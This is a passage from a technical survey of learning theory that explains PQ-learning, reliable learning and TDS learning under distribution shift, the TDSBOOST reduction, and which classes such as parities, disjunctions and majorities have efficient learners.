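Since c\* is 0 on P, the last term is err_P(h), measured against c\*. The definition of PQ-learning does not bound this error, so a PQ-learner may answer 1 on points that are common under P and absent under Q, and all of these would be false positives of g. Kalai and Kanade therefore use the even mixture of P and Q as the test distribution, which, as before, also limits the errors on P. Running the PQ-learner with accuracy ε/4 gives rej_P(h) ≤ ε/4 and err_P(h) + err_Q(h) ≤ ε/2, so false⁺(g) ≤ 3ε/4.

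A false negative of g is an input with label 1 on which h answers 0. Either c\* is also 0 there, or h disagrees with c\*:

false⁻(g) ≤ Pr_D[c\*(x) = 0 and y = 1] + err_Q(h) ≤ opt₊ + ε/2.

Both requirements of positive reliable learning hold. To sample from P or Q, the learner draws from D until the right label appears, which takes a long time if that label is rare. If one label has probability below about ε/2, the learner can skip the whole procedure and always predict the other label. Exchanging the labels gives a negative reliable learner, with the positive examples as training data, the negative examples as test data, and ⊥ replaced by 0.

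In the invented mailbox of 100 messages, P is uniform over the 70 genuine messages and Q over the 30 spam messages. Two genuine messages contain five suspicious words, so only rules with t ≥ 6 fit the training data, and c\* is the rule with t = 6. This rule marks the ten spam messages with six suspicious words, but the rule with t = 7 does not, so a PQ-learner with a small ε must reject nearly all of them, and g then marks them as spam. All rules with t ≥ 6 give label 0 to the 20 spam messages with four suspicious words. If h outputs 0 on them, g misses exactly these 20, which matches opt₊ = 0.20. But h may instead reject them, because no training message contains four suspicious words. In that case g catches all 30 spam messages with no false positives, which no rule in C can do.

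### The role of the constant functions

The function c\* exists only because the constant function 0 belongs to C. If C contained only the halfspaces whose boundary passes through the origin, and D included small clusters of points labeled 0 around two opposite points, no function in C would fit the training data, so the PQ-learner's guarantee would not apply. The negative reliable learner needs the constant function 1 in C for the same reason.

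Adding the constants to C does not make PQ-learning much harder. Suppose a PQ-learner works for C without them, and all the training labels are 0. A learner for the larger class can run it on the mixture of P and Q and change each answer of 1 to ⊥. If the resulting classifier rejects few fresh points of P, the new learner can use it, because it makes no errors if f is the constant 0 and few if f is in C. If it rejects many, then f is almost certainly not in C, so f must be the constant 0 and the new learner can answer 0 everywhere. The same argument with 0 and 1 swapped covers training labels that are all 1.

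The constant 0 also gives a shorter proof than the published one. It fits the training data as well as c\* does, so h must be nearly right on Q whichever of the two is the true rule. Therefore h answers 1 on at most a fraction ε of Q, and it answers 0 where c\* is 1 on at most a fraction ε of Q. Now let g be 1 exactly where h rejects. Then false⁺(g) ≤ rej_P(h) ≤ ε, without any mixture, and false⁻(g) ≤ opt₊ + 2ε, so g is a positive reliable classifier. The failure probability doubles because h has to satisfy two guarantees at once.

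### What "equivalent" covers

Both reductions preserve polynomial running time, but the exponents may differ greatly. For a final accuracy of 0.1, the converse reduction needs one call with accuracy 0.025, whereas Slice-and-Dice may need hundreds of calls with far greater accuracy. Neither reduction changes the dimension d, so for a fixed ε, slower running times carry over too. For example, an algorithm that takes time exponential in √d for one problem gives an algorithm for the other that also takes time exponential in √d.

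The equivalence concerns learners that work for all distributions. If the inputs of D are Gaussian, P is only the part of the Gaussian with label 0, and this part can have almost any shape because the labels are arbitrary. A PQ-learner that works only for Gaussian training data would therefore be useless in the reduction.

Both definitions also let a learner output functions outside C, and the reductions rely on this. In the mailbox example, g may be 1 on messages with four or six suspicious words but 0 on messages with five, which no threshold rule can reproduce. The theorems therefore leave open what happens when a learner must output a member of C.

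### Rejecting the whole test set

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, proposed a coarser way to refuse. Their model, TDS learning, gives the learner the same data as PQ-learning, but the learner must either reject the test set as a whole or accept it and output an ordinary classifier h: X → {0, 1}. For all P, Q and f in C, two conditions must hold with probability at least 1 − δ:

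- Soundness: if the learner accepts, then Pr_{x∼Q}[h(x) ≠ f(x)] ≤ ε.
- Completeness: if P = Q, the learner accepts.

TDS learning looks much easier than PQ-learning, because the learner may reject the whole test set if P and Q differ at all. In the mushroom example, P is uniform over 100 species and Q is uniform over ten, one of which is new. A TDS learner may reject the whole test set, while a PQ-learner with a small ε has to classify the nine old species.

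Still, a TDS learner cannot simply check that P = Q and then run a PAC learner. Klivans and colleagues point out that this check can require a number of samples exponential in d, even in simple cases. The learner also cannot check h on labelled test examples, because it has none.

The same work showed that a PQ-learner easily yields a TDS learner. One way is to run the PQ-learner with accuracy ε/4, estimate rej_Q(h) to within ε/4 from fresh unlabelled points, and accept if the estimate is at most ε/2. If P = Q, then rej_Q(h) = rej_P(h) ≤ ε/4, so the estimate is at most ε/2 and the learner accepts. Whenever it accepts, rej_Q(h) is at most 3ε/4, so replacing each ⊥ with an arbitrary label raises the error rate from at most ε/4 to at most ε. The procedure leaves P and Q unchanged, so it also works for learners designed for one particular training distribution.

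No one proved the opposite direction until 2026, when Klivans and colleagues gave TDSBOOST, an algorithm that turns a distribution-free TDS learner for any class C into a PQ-learner for C. The algorithm must first find which inputs cause the TDS learner to reject.

The mushroom example shows what such an algorithm should achieve. The new species occurs only under Q, so the classifier should reject it. The 91 old species missing from the test data occur only under P, where wrong answers do not count, so any answer will do. The remaining nine species together have probability 0.09 under P and 0.9 under Q, but both distributions are uniform within this group. If a TDS learner receives only mushrooms from this group, completeness requires it to accept, and soundness then ensures that its classifier is accurate on them. This holds even if the learner would reject the full test set.

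### From a rejected set to a test for single points

Let A be a TDS learner with accuracy ε and failure probability 0.01 that uses m test points. If A almost always accepts on P and Q, its classifier has few errors on Q, and the PQ-learner can use it without rejecting anything. The difficult case is when A rejects with probability at least 0.02. On test points from P, it would reject with probability at most 0.01. A is therefore more likely to accept m points from P than m points from Q, by at least 0.01, so it weakly distinguishes sets of m points.

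TDSBOOST needs a test for single points because a selective classifier must decide on inputs one at a time. It first fixes the labelled training set. The gap of 0.01 is an average over training sets, so at least 1 in 200 training sets has a gap of at least 0.005. The algorithm draws multiple training sets, measures the gap for each by running A on fresh points, and keeps one whose gap is at least 0.003.

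Next comes what theorists call a hybrid argument. Let a_i be the probability that A accepts a test set whose first i points come from Q and whose other m − i points come from P. Then

0.003 ≤ a_0 − a_m = (a_0 − a_1) + (a_1 − a_2) + … + (a_{m−1} − a_m),

so at least one of the m differences on the right is 0.003/m or more. For that i, the two kinds of test set differ only in the origin of the i-th point. The algorithm draws the other m − 1 points once, stores them, and puts the point x that it wants to examine into the i-th place. If A accepts, the test assigns x to P, and if A rejects, it assigns x to Q.

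Not every choice of the stored points works, because 0.003/m is again only an average. A fraction of order 1/m of the choices gives an advantage of order 1/m, meaning that the probability of the test assigning a point to P is higher by that amount for points of P than for points of Q. TDSBOOST tries on the order of m choices for each of the m places and measures the advantage of each choice on fresh points. Klivans and colleagues note that Kothari and Livni used a similar argument in 2018 to turn a test for random labels into a learner.

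In the mushroom example, suppose that A takes ten test points and rejects if any of them belongs to the new species. Then a_i = 0.9^i, which falls from 1 to about 0.35 as i goes from 0 to 10, with the largest drop, from 1 to 0.9, at the first step. With nine stored mushrooms from P, A accepts the set exactly when x belongs to an old species, so the test recognizes the new species perfectly. Usually the test is much worse, because A may react to small statistical differences that are detectable only in a large sample. With the constants in the proof, the advantage for m = 1,000 can be less than one in a million.

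### Why ordinary boosting fails

Boosting methods combine many classifiers, each slightly better than guessing, into an accurate one. The best-known method, AdaBoost, trains each new classifier with more weight on the examples that earlier classifiers got wrong. Here the examples are points from P and Q, and the aim is to tell which distribution each point came from.

After some rounds, AdaBoost would use reweighted distributions P′ and Q′. If A rejects on these, the hybrid argument supplies another weak test and boosting continues. But if A accepts, it provides no test, so boosting cannot continue, and A's classifier is accurate on Q′ but may not be on Q. For example, if a set of inputs has probability 0.5 under Q and 0.01 under Q′, a classifier with an error rate of 0.01 on Q′ may be wrong on the entire set, which gives it an error rate of 0.5 on Q.

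Accuracy does carry over if the algorithm divides the inputs into separate regions instead of reweighting them. Suppose A accepts on each of the regions R₁, R₂, …, and its classifier for each R_j has an error rate of at most ε on the points of Q in that region. The total error rate on Q is then at most Q(R₁)·ε + Q(R₂)·ε + … ≤ ε. An acceptance is now useful because it completes the work on one region.

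### Sorting the inputs with a branching program

*Martingale Boosting* (Long and Servedio, 2008) described a boosting method that divides the inputs in this way. The method builds a branching program, a flow chart of tests arranged in levels, where separate paths can meet again. In TDSBOOST, each point starts at the single node on the first level. A weak test at each node sends the point right if the test assigns it to P and left if the test assigns it to Q.

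A node's position on its level depends only on how many right turns a point took to reach it, not on their order. Level t therefore has t nodes, whereas a binary tree would have 2^{t−1}. The algorithm builds a separate test for each node from the points of P and Q that reach it.

A point thus takes a random walk through the program. If every test sends points of P to the right and points of Q to the left, each with probability slightly above one half, the two groups drift apart in proportion to the number of steps T. The random spread grows only like √T, so with enough levels nearly all the points of P end up on the right and nearly all the points of Q on the left.

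The weak tests do not always have this property. Suppose a test sends 99 per cent of P and 98 per cent of Q to the right. It carries some information, but both groups drift to the right. Long and Servedio correct this by overruling the test at random. Let r be the share of points from an even mixture of P and Q that receive the more common answer, here 0.985. The program keeps the test's answer with probability 1/(2r), which is about 0.508, and otherwise gives the less common answer. This correction sends 50.25 per cent of P right and 50.25 per cent of Q left, and it removes at most half of the test's advantage.

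If each test is right with probability at least 1/2 + γ on an even mixture of P and Q, then after T levels at most a fraction exp(−γ²T/8) of either P or Q ends up on the wrong side. With T = (8/γ²)·ln(2/ε), this fraction is ε/2. In TDSBOOST, γ is of order 1/m, so the program needs on the order of m²·log(1/ε) levels.

### The three kinds of region

TDSBOOST adds early exits to this scheme. It processes the nodes level by level and does the following at each one.

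1. Estimate the probabilities that a point of P and a point of Q reach the node. If the estimate for P is below 3ε/(4T(T + 1)), make the node an exit where the classifier outputs ⊥. If the estimate for Q is below this limit, make it an exit where the classifier outputs 1.
2. Otherwise, run A repeatedly on the points of P and Q that reach the node. If it accepts at least 95 per cent of the time, make the node an exit where a majority vote of A's classifiers gives the label.
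3. Otherwise, A rejects often enough for the hybrid argument. Build a weak test from it, balance the test, and send the points on to the next level.

At nodes on the last level where A does not accept, the classifier outputs 1 if at least half of the point's turns were to the right, and ⊥ otherwise.

Every exit therefore belongs to a region where P has very little mass, a region where Q has very little mass, or a region on which A accepts. Rejecting is safe where P has little mass, because PQ-learning counts rejections only on P. Any answer is safe where Q has little mass, because PQ-learning counts errors only on Q.

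The totals must stay small even though there may be very many exits. The estimates in step 1 are accurate to within ε/(4T(T + 1)), so an exit created in that step receives at most a fraction ε/(T(T + 1)) of P or of Q, whichever is rare there. The program has T(T + 1)/2 nodes, so these exits together account for at most ε/2. On the last level, at most a fraction ε/2 of the even mixture is on the wrong side, so at most a fraction ε of P and at most a fraction ε of Q is too.

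At the exits where A accepts, each run of A has a small chance of returning a bad classifier. In ordinary PAC learning, we could detect this with fresh labelled examples, but here we have no labels from Q. A majority vote over the classifiers from repeated runs solves the problem, but increases the error bound by a constant factor. Suppose at most a quarter of the classifiers are bad. Wherever the majority is wrong, at least half of all the classifiers are wrong, so at least a quarter of all the classifiers are good but wrong at that point. Each good classifier has an error rate of at most ε, so this can happen on at most a fraction 4ε of the points of Q that reach the exit. The fractions of Q that reach the different exits add up to at most 1, so the total error from these exits is also at most 4ε.

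| Exit | Output | Adds to rej_P | Adds to err_Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| P rarely arrives | ⊥ | ≤ ε/2 | 0 |
| Q rarely arrives | 1 | 0 | ≤ ε/2 |
| Last level, left half | ⊥ | ≤ ε | 0 |
| Last level, right half | 1 | 0 | ≤ ε |
| A accepts | majority vote | 0 | ≤ 4ε |
| Total | | ≤ 1.5ε | ≤ 5.5ε |

To reach a final accuracy of ε, it is therefore enough to run the whole procedure with ε/6.

At the exits that Q rarely reaches, the classifier outputs 1 regardless of the training labels. It may be wrong there on a large part of P, even though the training set contains many labelled examples from that part. The mixture step in Kalai and Kanade's proof is therefore necessary when the PQ-learner is TDSBOOST. Under the mixture of P and Q, a region that contains much of P does not count as rare.

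### What the resulting classifier costs

TDSBOOST calls A a number of times that is polynomial in m, 1/ε and log(1/δ), so it is theoretically efficient whenever A is. But the program can be very large. For m = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, m²·ln(1/ε) is about 2.3 million. A program with that many levels could have 2.65 trillion nodes, and the constants in the proof require many more levels.

Prediction also takes a lot of computation. The weak test at a node consists of a stored training set, m − 1 stored test points and the learner A. To classify a new input, the program has to run A at every node on the input's path, which could mean millions of runs, so the classifier must contain the code of A or have access to it. Slice-and-Dice, by contrast, calls the reliable learner only during training. Its final classifier evaluates c and at most a few hundred stored functions.

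The classifier is also randomized, because balancing randomly overrides the tests. The same input may get a label one time and ⊥ the next. The bounds on errors and rejections hold on average over these random choices and the inputs.

The reduction is therefore useful for comparing the problems, not as a practical way to build a selective classifier. Distribution-free TDS learning, PQ-learning and reliable learning are equally hard up to polynomial factors, so evidence that one of them is hard for a class applies to all three. For halfspaces, this equivalence gave the first evidence that no efficient distribution-free TDS learner exists.

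The equivalence also implies that any TDS learner can be made to tolerate small shifts. By definition, a TDS learner may reject whenever P and Q differ. Converting it into a PQ-learner and back gives a TDS learner that also accepts when TV(P, Q) is at most a small constant times ε, because rej_Q(h) ≤ rej_P(h) + TV(P, Q).

The proof assumes that f gives all the labels in both training and test, though Klivans and colleagues also prove a version for noisy labels with weaker bounds. It also requires A to work on the part of P that reaches each node, which may differ greatly from P. If A works only for distributions with a certain property, the reduction still succeeds as long as every restriction of P keeps that property. For example, if all inputs are strings of d bits, or if all lie at least some fixed distance from the boundary of the target halfspace, the same is true of the inputs at every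 node. But a Gaussian distribution restricted in this way is no longer Gaussian. In 2026 it was still open whether TDS learning and PQ-learning are equally hard for a fixed training distribution.

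## Classes with efficient learners for every training distribution

Some classes have an efficient solver that the reductions can start from. Parities, for instance, have a PQ-learner that can be described in a few lines. Other classes have only one of the two reliable learners, or have both but with superpolynomial running time.

### Parities

A parity function f on strings of d bits adds up, mod 2, the bits in a hidden set of positions. If we add two strings bit by bit mod 2, their labels add in the same way, so f(x + z) = f(x) + f(z). The training labels therefore determine the label of every string in the span V of the training inputs, which is the set of all their sums. Kalai and Kanade's learner uses Gaussian elimination to find a parity function ĉ that fits the training data. It outputs ĉ(x) if x is in V and rejects x otherwise.

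Suppose d = 4 and the training data are 1100 with label 1 and 0110 with label 0. Their sum is 1010, so its label must be 1 + 0 = 1. Four parities fit the data, with T equal to {1}, {1, 4}, {2, 3} or {2, 3, 4}, and all four give 1010 the label 1. On 0001, two of them output 0 and two output 1, so the learner rejects it. The span contains only 0000, 1100, 0110 and 1010, and the learner rejects the other twelve strings.

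On V, every parity that fits the data agrees with f, so the learner makes no errors, whatever Q is. It does not use the test inputs, which a learner for intervals needs. It only remains to prove that P puts little probability outside V.

Take a point x outside V. Either label for x is compatible with the training data, and each leaves the same number of parities, so exactly half of the parities that fit the data are wrong on x. If we choose one of them at random, its expected error on P is therefore at least half of the missed probability:

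E[err_P(ĉ)] ≥ ½·Pr_{x∼P}[x ∉ V].

With enough examples, however, every parity that fits the data is accurate. There are 2^d parities, and one with error above ε/2 fits m random examples with probability at most e^{−εm/2}. So if m ≥ (2/ε)·(d·ln 2 + ln(1/δ)), then with probability at least 1 − δ every parity that fits has error at most ε/2, and P puts probability at most ε outside V. For d = 100, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, about 1,450 examples are enough.

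Reliable learning also requires the constant function 1, which is not a parity. Appending a 1 to every input solves this, because the constant and the complement of every parity are then parities on d + 1 bits. With the extra bit, the learner has to reject more points. For example, the training points 1100 and 0110 no longer determine the label of 1010, because 11001 and 01101 add up to 10100, not 10101.

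Applying the converse reduction to this learner gives a simple positive reliable learner that answers 0 on the span of the negative examples and 1 everywhere else. A parity with no false positives is 0 on all the negative examples and therefore on all their sums, so it also misses every positive that this rule misses. The rule is usually not a parity, but the definition of reliable learning allows that.

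One weakness of the span is that it varies with the sample. Suppose P gives probability 1/m to a single string u and spreads the rest evenly over a subspace that does not contain u. A sample of m points misses u with probability about 0.37, so two learners trained on separate samples will often disagree about whether to reject u. Noivirt, Sorrell and Tsfadia (2026), in *Computationally Efficient Replicable Learning of Parities and Applications*, gave a polynomial-time algorithm that finds a subspace of the span covering a fraction 1 − ε of the distribution. Two runs that use the same random bits on independent samples find the same subspace with high probability. Their aim was ordinary PAC learning, but a PQ-learner could use this subspace in place of V, and two such learners with the same random bits would then usually reject the same points.

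### Parities with noisy labels

In learning parity with noise, the inputs are uniformly random, and each label is the parity of the input bits in an unknown set T, flipped with probability η < 1/2. An agnostic learner would solve this problem. The true parity f has error η on the noisy data, and any classifier h has error η + (1 − 2η)·Pr[h(x) ≠ f(x)]. If h comes within ε of the optimum, it therefore disagrees with f on at most a fraction ε/(1 − 2η) of the inputs, which is 0.05 for η = 0.1 and ε = 0.04. We can test whether position i is in T by comparing h's outputs on a random input and on the same input with bit i flipped, which should differ exactly when i is in T. With these values of η and ε, each comparison is right with probability at least 0.9, so a majority vote over several inputs for each position recovers T.

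*Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN* (Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) lists the best known running times for this problem as 2^{O(ηd)}, or 2^{O(d/log d)} for a learner that can get about that many examples. With only d^{1+ε} examples, for a small constant ε > 0, the second bound rises to 2^{O(d/log log d)}. Some public-key encryption schemes, in which anyone can encrypt a message but only the owner of a secret key can read it, also depend on the problem being hard. Alekhnovich's scheme is based on the problem being hard when η is only about 1/√d.

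The belief in this hardness rests mostly on failed attempts since 1994 to find an algorithm. An algorithm for random instances of a related problem, learning with errors, would provably also solve the hardest instances of certain lattice problems. Aggarwal and colleagues proved a weaker result of this type for parities with as little noise as Alekhnovich's scheme uses. They showed that an efficient solver would give, for every linear code, either a way to decode it from random noise or a way to tell noisy codewords of its dual code from random strings. They call the assumption that no algorithm can do this "non-standard".

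Noivirt and colleagues also cite a 2001 theorem of Håstad for the NP-hardness of agnostically learning parities. The theorem concerns finding a parity that fits many of the labels, which an ERM must do, so Rejectron is very unlikely to be efficient for parities. An agnostic learner may also output functions that are not parities, and for such learners the noisy problem is better evidence of hardness.

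A reliable learner for parities does not break the cryptography. When noise flips labels in both directions, the only parity without false positives is the constant 0, so opt₊ is about one half and a positive reliable learner may answer 0 everywhere. The short learner above answers 0 everywhere once the negative examples span the whole space, which happens quickly. Parities are therefore the main, though conditional, evidence that PQ-learning is easier than agnostic learning.

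### Elimination and the classes with one reliable learner

A disjunction is an OR of literals, where a literal is a variable or its negation. Kanade and Thaler describe a positive reliable learner for disjunctions that uses only the negative examples. It starts with the OR of all 2d literals and deletes every literal that is true on some negative example.

Let c be a disjunction without false positives. All its literals are false on every negative example, so the learner never deletes any of them, and its output h is 1 wherever c is 1. Hence h has no more false negatives than c. It has a false positive only when a surviving literal is true on a negative example. If a random example is negative and makes a given literal true with probability at least ε/(2d), that literal survives m examples with probability at most e^{−εm/(2d)}. With m = (2d/ε)·ln(2d/δ), the learner deletes all such literals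 with probability at least 1 − δ, and the remaining literals then produce a false positive with probability at most ε.

The same method works for k-DNF formulas, which are ORs of conjunctions with at most k literals each. The learner treats every such conjunction as a new variable. For any fixed k, the number of these variables is polynomial in d; for d = 100 and k = 3, it is about 1.3 million. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (Huang and Juba, 2026) traces the observation to Kanade and Thaler and to Juba, and notes that Bshouty and Burroughs attributed it to Valiant's 1984 paper. Positive reliable learning had earlier been called "heuristic learning".

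Swapping the labels turns disjunctions into conjunctions, so conjunctions have an efficient negative reliable learner. It starts with the AND of all literals and deletes each literal that is false on some positive example. A positive reliable learner for conjunctions, however, would yield a PAC learner for DNF formulas.

Kalai and Kanade state their theorem for classes with both reliable learners, but their Lemma 1 implies a one-sided guarantee under covariate shift for classes with only one. Dicing the part where c(x) = 0 calls only the positive reliable learner, so if we have no negative reliable learner, we can dice this part and leave the other alone. By the lemma, we then still reject few points of P, and an answer of 0 is rarely wrong under Q, but an answer of 1 has no guarantee. With only a negative reliable learner, we dice the part where c(x) = 1, and the guarantee under Q covers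 answers of 1 instead of 0.

For disjunctions, elimination gives this half of the guarantee without any rejections. The true f has no false positives, so h is 1 wherever f is 1, and every 0 is correct under every Q. Elimination does not give the other half, which can fail badly. Suppose, ignoring negations, that f marks a message as spam if it contains at least one word from an unknown list. Elimination keeps every word that never occurred in a genuine training message. The resulting h catches all spam, but if every genuine test message contains a word that came into use after training, h marks them all as spam.

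### Points whose labels the data leave open

The learner for parities rejects exactly those points whose labels the training data do not determine. The same rule can be applied to any class without causing errors, and the test is often easy. The learner adds x to the training data with label 0 and checks whether some function in C still fits, then does the same with label 1. If only one label fits, it must be correct. This test requires only a procedure for fitting noise-free labels.

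In the four-bit example, suppose 1010 has the label 0. The inputs 1100, 0110 and 1010 add up to 0000, but their labels add up to 1. Every parity gives 0000 the label 0, so 1010 cannot have the label 0. Noivirt and colleagues use the same criterion to recognize data that no parity fits.

The test is just as easy for conjunctions. Elimination gives the conjunction with the most literals that is 1 on all the positive examples, and if it is wrong on a negative example, no conjunction fits. But the undetermined points may make up nearly all of P.

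Let P be uniform over strings of 40 bits and let f be 0 everywhere, which is the conjunction "x₁ and not x₁". For any string x outside the training data, the conjunction of the 40 literals that are true at x is 1 at x and 0 at every other string. It fits the data, as f does, so the label of x is undetermined. There are about 1.1 trillion 40-bit strings, and a million training examples determine the labels of fewer than one in a million of them, so the rule would reject practically every fresh point from P.

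This cannot happen for parities, because a random parity that fits the data is wrong on half of the undetermined points. If many points were undetermined, that parity would have a large error on P, which the sample size rules out. In the example, each conjunction is wrong at only one undetermined point, and that point differs from one conjunction to the next. Every conjunction therefore has a very small error on P, but there is almost no point whose label they all agree on.

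A PQ-learner for conjunctions must therefore answer on most undetermined points and use the test sample to find those where answering risks too much error. In the example, it can answer 0 nearly everywhere unless a single conjunction that fits the training data equals 1 on a noticeable share of Q. Elimination cannot find such a conjunction, because it needs positive examples to decide which literals to delete, and the example has none.

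### Brute force in a fixed number of dimensions

When inputs have few coordinates, a learner can find the best function by trying every way the class can divide the sample. A halfspace in d dimensions divides n points in the same way as some hyperplane through d of them, except possibly for those d points. There are at most n^d such hyperplanes, so for fixed d an ERM runs in polynomial time. The same is true of intervals and of boxes with sides parallel to the axes, because the learner only needs to try boundaries at the coordinates of the sample points. Rejectron then gives an efficient PQ-learner without reliable learning.

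The restriction to a fixed dimension is severe. With 10,000 points in the plane, there are about 50 million pairs to try, which is feasible. With the same number of points in ten dimensions, there are about 3·10³³ sets of ten points, which is too many to try. Klivans and colleagues note that ERM is NP-hard even for very simple classes when the dimension is part of the input.

### One-sided polynomial approximations

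Between polynomial time and brute force there are running times such as 2^{√d}. Kanade and Thaler reached this range with polynomials. For d-bit inputs, call a polynomial p a positive one-sided ε-approximation of f if

- −ε ≤ p(x) ≤ ε wherever f(x) = 0, and
- p(x) ≥ 1 − ε wherever f(x) = 1.

A negative one-sided approximation of f is a polynomial p that is within ε of 1 where f is 1 and at most ε where f is 0. The older method for agnostic learning requires p to be close to f everywhere. A one-sided approximation can be arbitrarily negative where f is 0, so its degree can be considerably lower.

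Suppose that every function in C has a positive one-sided ε-approximation of degree r. The learner collects labelled examples (x_i, y_i) and looks for a polynomial p of degree r that minimizes

Σ_{i: y_i = 1} max(0, 1 − p(x_i)), subject to p(x_i) ≤ ε for every i with y_i = 0.

This is a linear program in the roughly d^r coefficients of p, so the learner can solve it in time polynomial in d^r. To classify x, the learner answers 1 with probability p(x), clipped to [0, 1].

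To see why this works, let c be the best function in C without false positives and p\* its approximation. Since c is 0 on every negative example, p\* is at most ε there, so it satisfies the constraints. A positive example adds at most ε to the sum for p\* if c labels it 1, however large p\* is there, and at most 1 + ε if c labels it 0, because p\* is then at least −ε. The minimum is therefore at most the number of positive examples that c labels 0, plus ε per example. The learner outputs 0 on a positive example with probability at most max(0, 1 − p(x)), so the expected number of positive examples it mislabels in the sample is at most this minimum. It outputs 1 on a negative example with probability at most ε. If the coefficients of the polynomials are not too large, both bounds carry over to new data.

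A majority function is 1 when most of the variables in some chosen set are 1. To approximate one, Kanade and Thaler used Chebyshev polynomials, which stay between −1 and 1 on the interval from −1 to 1 and then grow very quickly. Take 99 variables and let t be the number of ones minus the number of zeros. The Chebyshev polynomial T₁₀ of degree 10 gives

p(x) = ⅛·T₁₀(1 + 2t/99)⁴,

which has degree 40. If the zeros are in the majority, the argument lies between −1 and 1, so p is between 0 and 1/8. With 50 ones and 49 zeros, p is already about 26, and with 99 ones it is about 3·10²⁸. An approximation that had to stay near 1 on that side could not grow like this.

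For d variables and a fixed ε, a degree of roughly √d is enough for both positive and negative approximations. Kanade and Thaler therefore learn majorities reliably in time 2^{Õ(√d)}, where the tilde hides logarithmic factors. Slice-and-Dice turns their learner into a PQ-learner whose running time has the same form. When Kanade and Thaler published their result in 2014, no agnostic learner for majorities with a running time of 2^{o(d)} was known, so their result was the first sign that reliable learning in both directions might be easier than agnostic learning.

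The sum of positive one-sided approximations of several functions also approximates their OR, because no term can fall far enough below 0 to cancel another. An OR of m majorities thus has a positive reliable learner that runs in time 2^{Õ(√(d·log m))}. The argument does not give a negative reliable learner, because negative approximations can take very negative values that cancel other terms.

The method is much weaker for halfspaces in general. If the coefficients are integers whose absolute values add up to W, the degree is about √W, which improves on brute force when W is well below d². But Kanade and Thaler show that some halfspaces require degree proportional to d, even for a one-sided approximation.

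Polynomials of degree about √d had long given an agnostic learner for conjunctions with running time 2^{Õ(√d)}. Diakonikolas, Kane and Ren (2025), in *Faster Algorithms for Agnostically Learning Disjunctions and their Implications*, reduced this to 2^{Õ(d^{1/3})} for disjunctions, and hence for conjunctions. Their learner adds the negated variables as extra inputs, so it only has to consider ORs of plain variables. Polynomials of degree about √r can approximate any such OR on strings with at most r ones, so degree about d^{1/3} is enough when r = d^{2/3}.

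That leaves the strings with more than r ones. If the best disjunction is 1 on nearly all of them, the learner can answer 1 there. Otherwise, it picks one of these strings at random and guesses that the best disjunction is 0 on it. If the guess is right, none of the variables that are 1 in this string belong to the disjunction, so the learner can drop them all and start again. Each correct guess removes more than r variables, so this can happen at most d/r = d^{1/3} times. Each guess is right with probability about ε, so about (1/ε)^{d^{1/3}} runs of the whole procedure are enough for one to succeed.

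Spoiling the labels converts this agnostic learner into a reliable one, and Slice-and-Dice then gives a PQ-learner for conjunctions. Both steps require higher accuracy, but the exponent grows only with log(1/ε), so the running time is still 2^{Õ(d^{1/3})} for a fixed ε. A smaller power of d in the exponent would also speed up PAC learning of DNF formulas, for which Klivans and Servedio's 2004 bound is also 2^{Õ(d^{1/3})}.

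## Classes for which an efficient learner is unlikely

There is probably no polynomial-time PQ-learner for conjunctions, because one would also give a polynomial-time PAC learner for DNF formulas. Conjunctions are nevertheless among the easiest classes to PAC-learn, since elimination only has to delete literals.

### How a learner for conjunctions would learn DNF formulas

Let φ be an unknown DNF formula, the OR of s conjunctions T₁, …, T_s, which are called its terms. The inputs come from an arbitrary distribution, φ gives the labels, and p is the probability of the label 1. Wherever φ is 0, every term is 0, so no term has false positives. Wherever φ is 1, at least one term is 1, so some term covers at least a fraction 1/s of the positives. This term is a conjunction, and therefore

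opt₊ ≤ p·(1 − 1/s).

A positive reliable learner for conjunctions, run with accuracy ε, outputs a function h with at most ε false positives and at most opt₊ + ε false negatives. The total error of h is at most p·(1 − 1/s) + 2ε.

Suppose that s = 10, half of the labels are 1, and ε = 0.01. The best term misses at most nine tenths of the positives, or 0.45 of all inputs. So h has an error of at most 0.45 + 0.02 = 0.47, which beats guessing by at least 0.03.

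Boosting can amplify this small advantage because the learner also succeeds on the reweighted distributions that boosting creates. Reweighting changes how often an input occurs but not its label, so φ still gives all the labels and only the balance between them can shift. If fewer than half are 1, the bound on the error of h gets smaller, and if many more than half are 1, the constant function 1 does better than h. The worst case is p ≈ 0.516, where both bounds are about 0.484, so the better of the two always has an advantage of at least 0.0157. With an advantage of γ in every round, AdaBoost's error on its training sample is at most exp(−2γ²T) after T rounds, so about 9,300 rounds bring it down to 0.01. In general, the advantage is of order 1/s and the number of rounds is of order s²·log(1/ε), which is polynomial. The result is a weighted vote of many functions and not a DNF formula, but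 PAC learning allows that.

A PQ-learner's rejections can also be used directly to predict φ. As in the converse reduction, the learner receives the negative examples as training data and the positive ones as test data. The constant 0 and the best term T both fit the training labels, so h can output 1 on at most 1 per cent of the positives, and it can output 0 where T is 1 on at most another 1 per cent. Since T is 1 on at least 10 per cent of the positives, h rejects at least 8 per cent of them, while it rejects at most 1 per cent of the negatives. A classifier that outputs 1 exactly where h rejects therefore has an error of at most ½·0.92 + ½·0.01 = 0.465.

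The observation is older than PQ-learning. Kalai and Kanade credit versions of it to Bshouty and Burroughs (2005) and to Kalai, Kanade and Mansour's 2012 journal paper on reliable learning. Pitt and Valiant studied a similar one-sided model in 1988.

### Other classes that inherit the barrier

Adding functions to a class cannot raise opt₊, so a positive reliable learner for a class that contains the conjunctions is also one for conjunctions. A PQ-learner for the larger class is also a PQ-learner for conjunctions, since every conjunction belongs to the larger class. The barrier therefore extends to every class that contains the conjunctions.

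Decision lists, which are chains of "if this literal is true, output this label, otherwise go on", are one such class. To compute a conjunction, the list outputs 0 as soon as it finds a false literal, and 1 if it finds none. Halfspaces are another such class. For example, the conjunction "x₁ and x₂ and not x₃" is the halfspace x₁ + x₂ − x₃ > 1.5. Both classes have polynomial-time PAC learners.

Swapping the labels 0 and 1 makes no difference to PQ-learning, so disjunctions are as hard as conjunctions, even though disjunctions have an efficient positive reliable learner. Forbidding negated variables does not make conjunctions easier, because Kalai and Kanade append to each input the negations of all its bits, which turns every conjunction into an AND of plain variables on 2d bits.

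The barrier also applies to ANDs of parities, because a single variable is a parity. Parities are easy to PQ-learn, and ANDs of parities are easy to PAC-learn, as Servedio (2025) explains in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*. A PQ-learner for a class may therefore not help with learning simple combinations of its functions.

### Halfspaces with a margin

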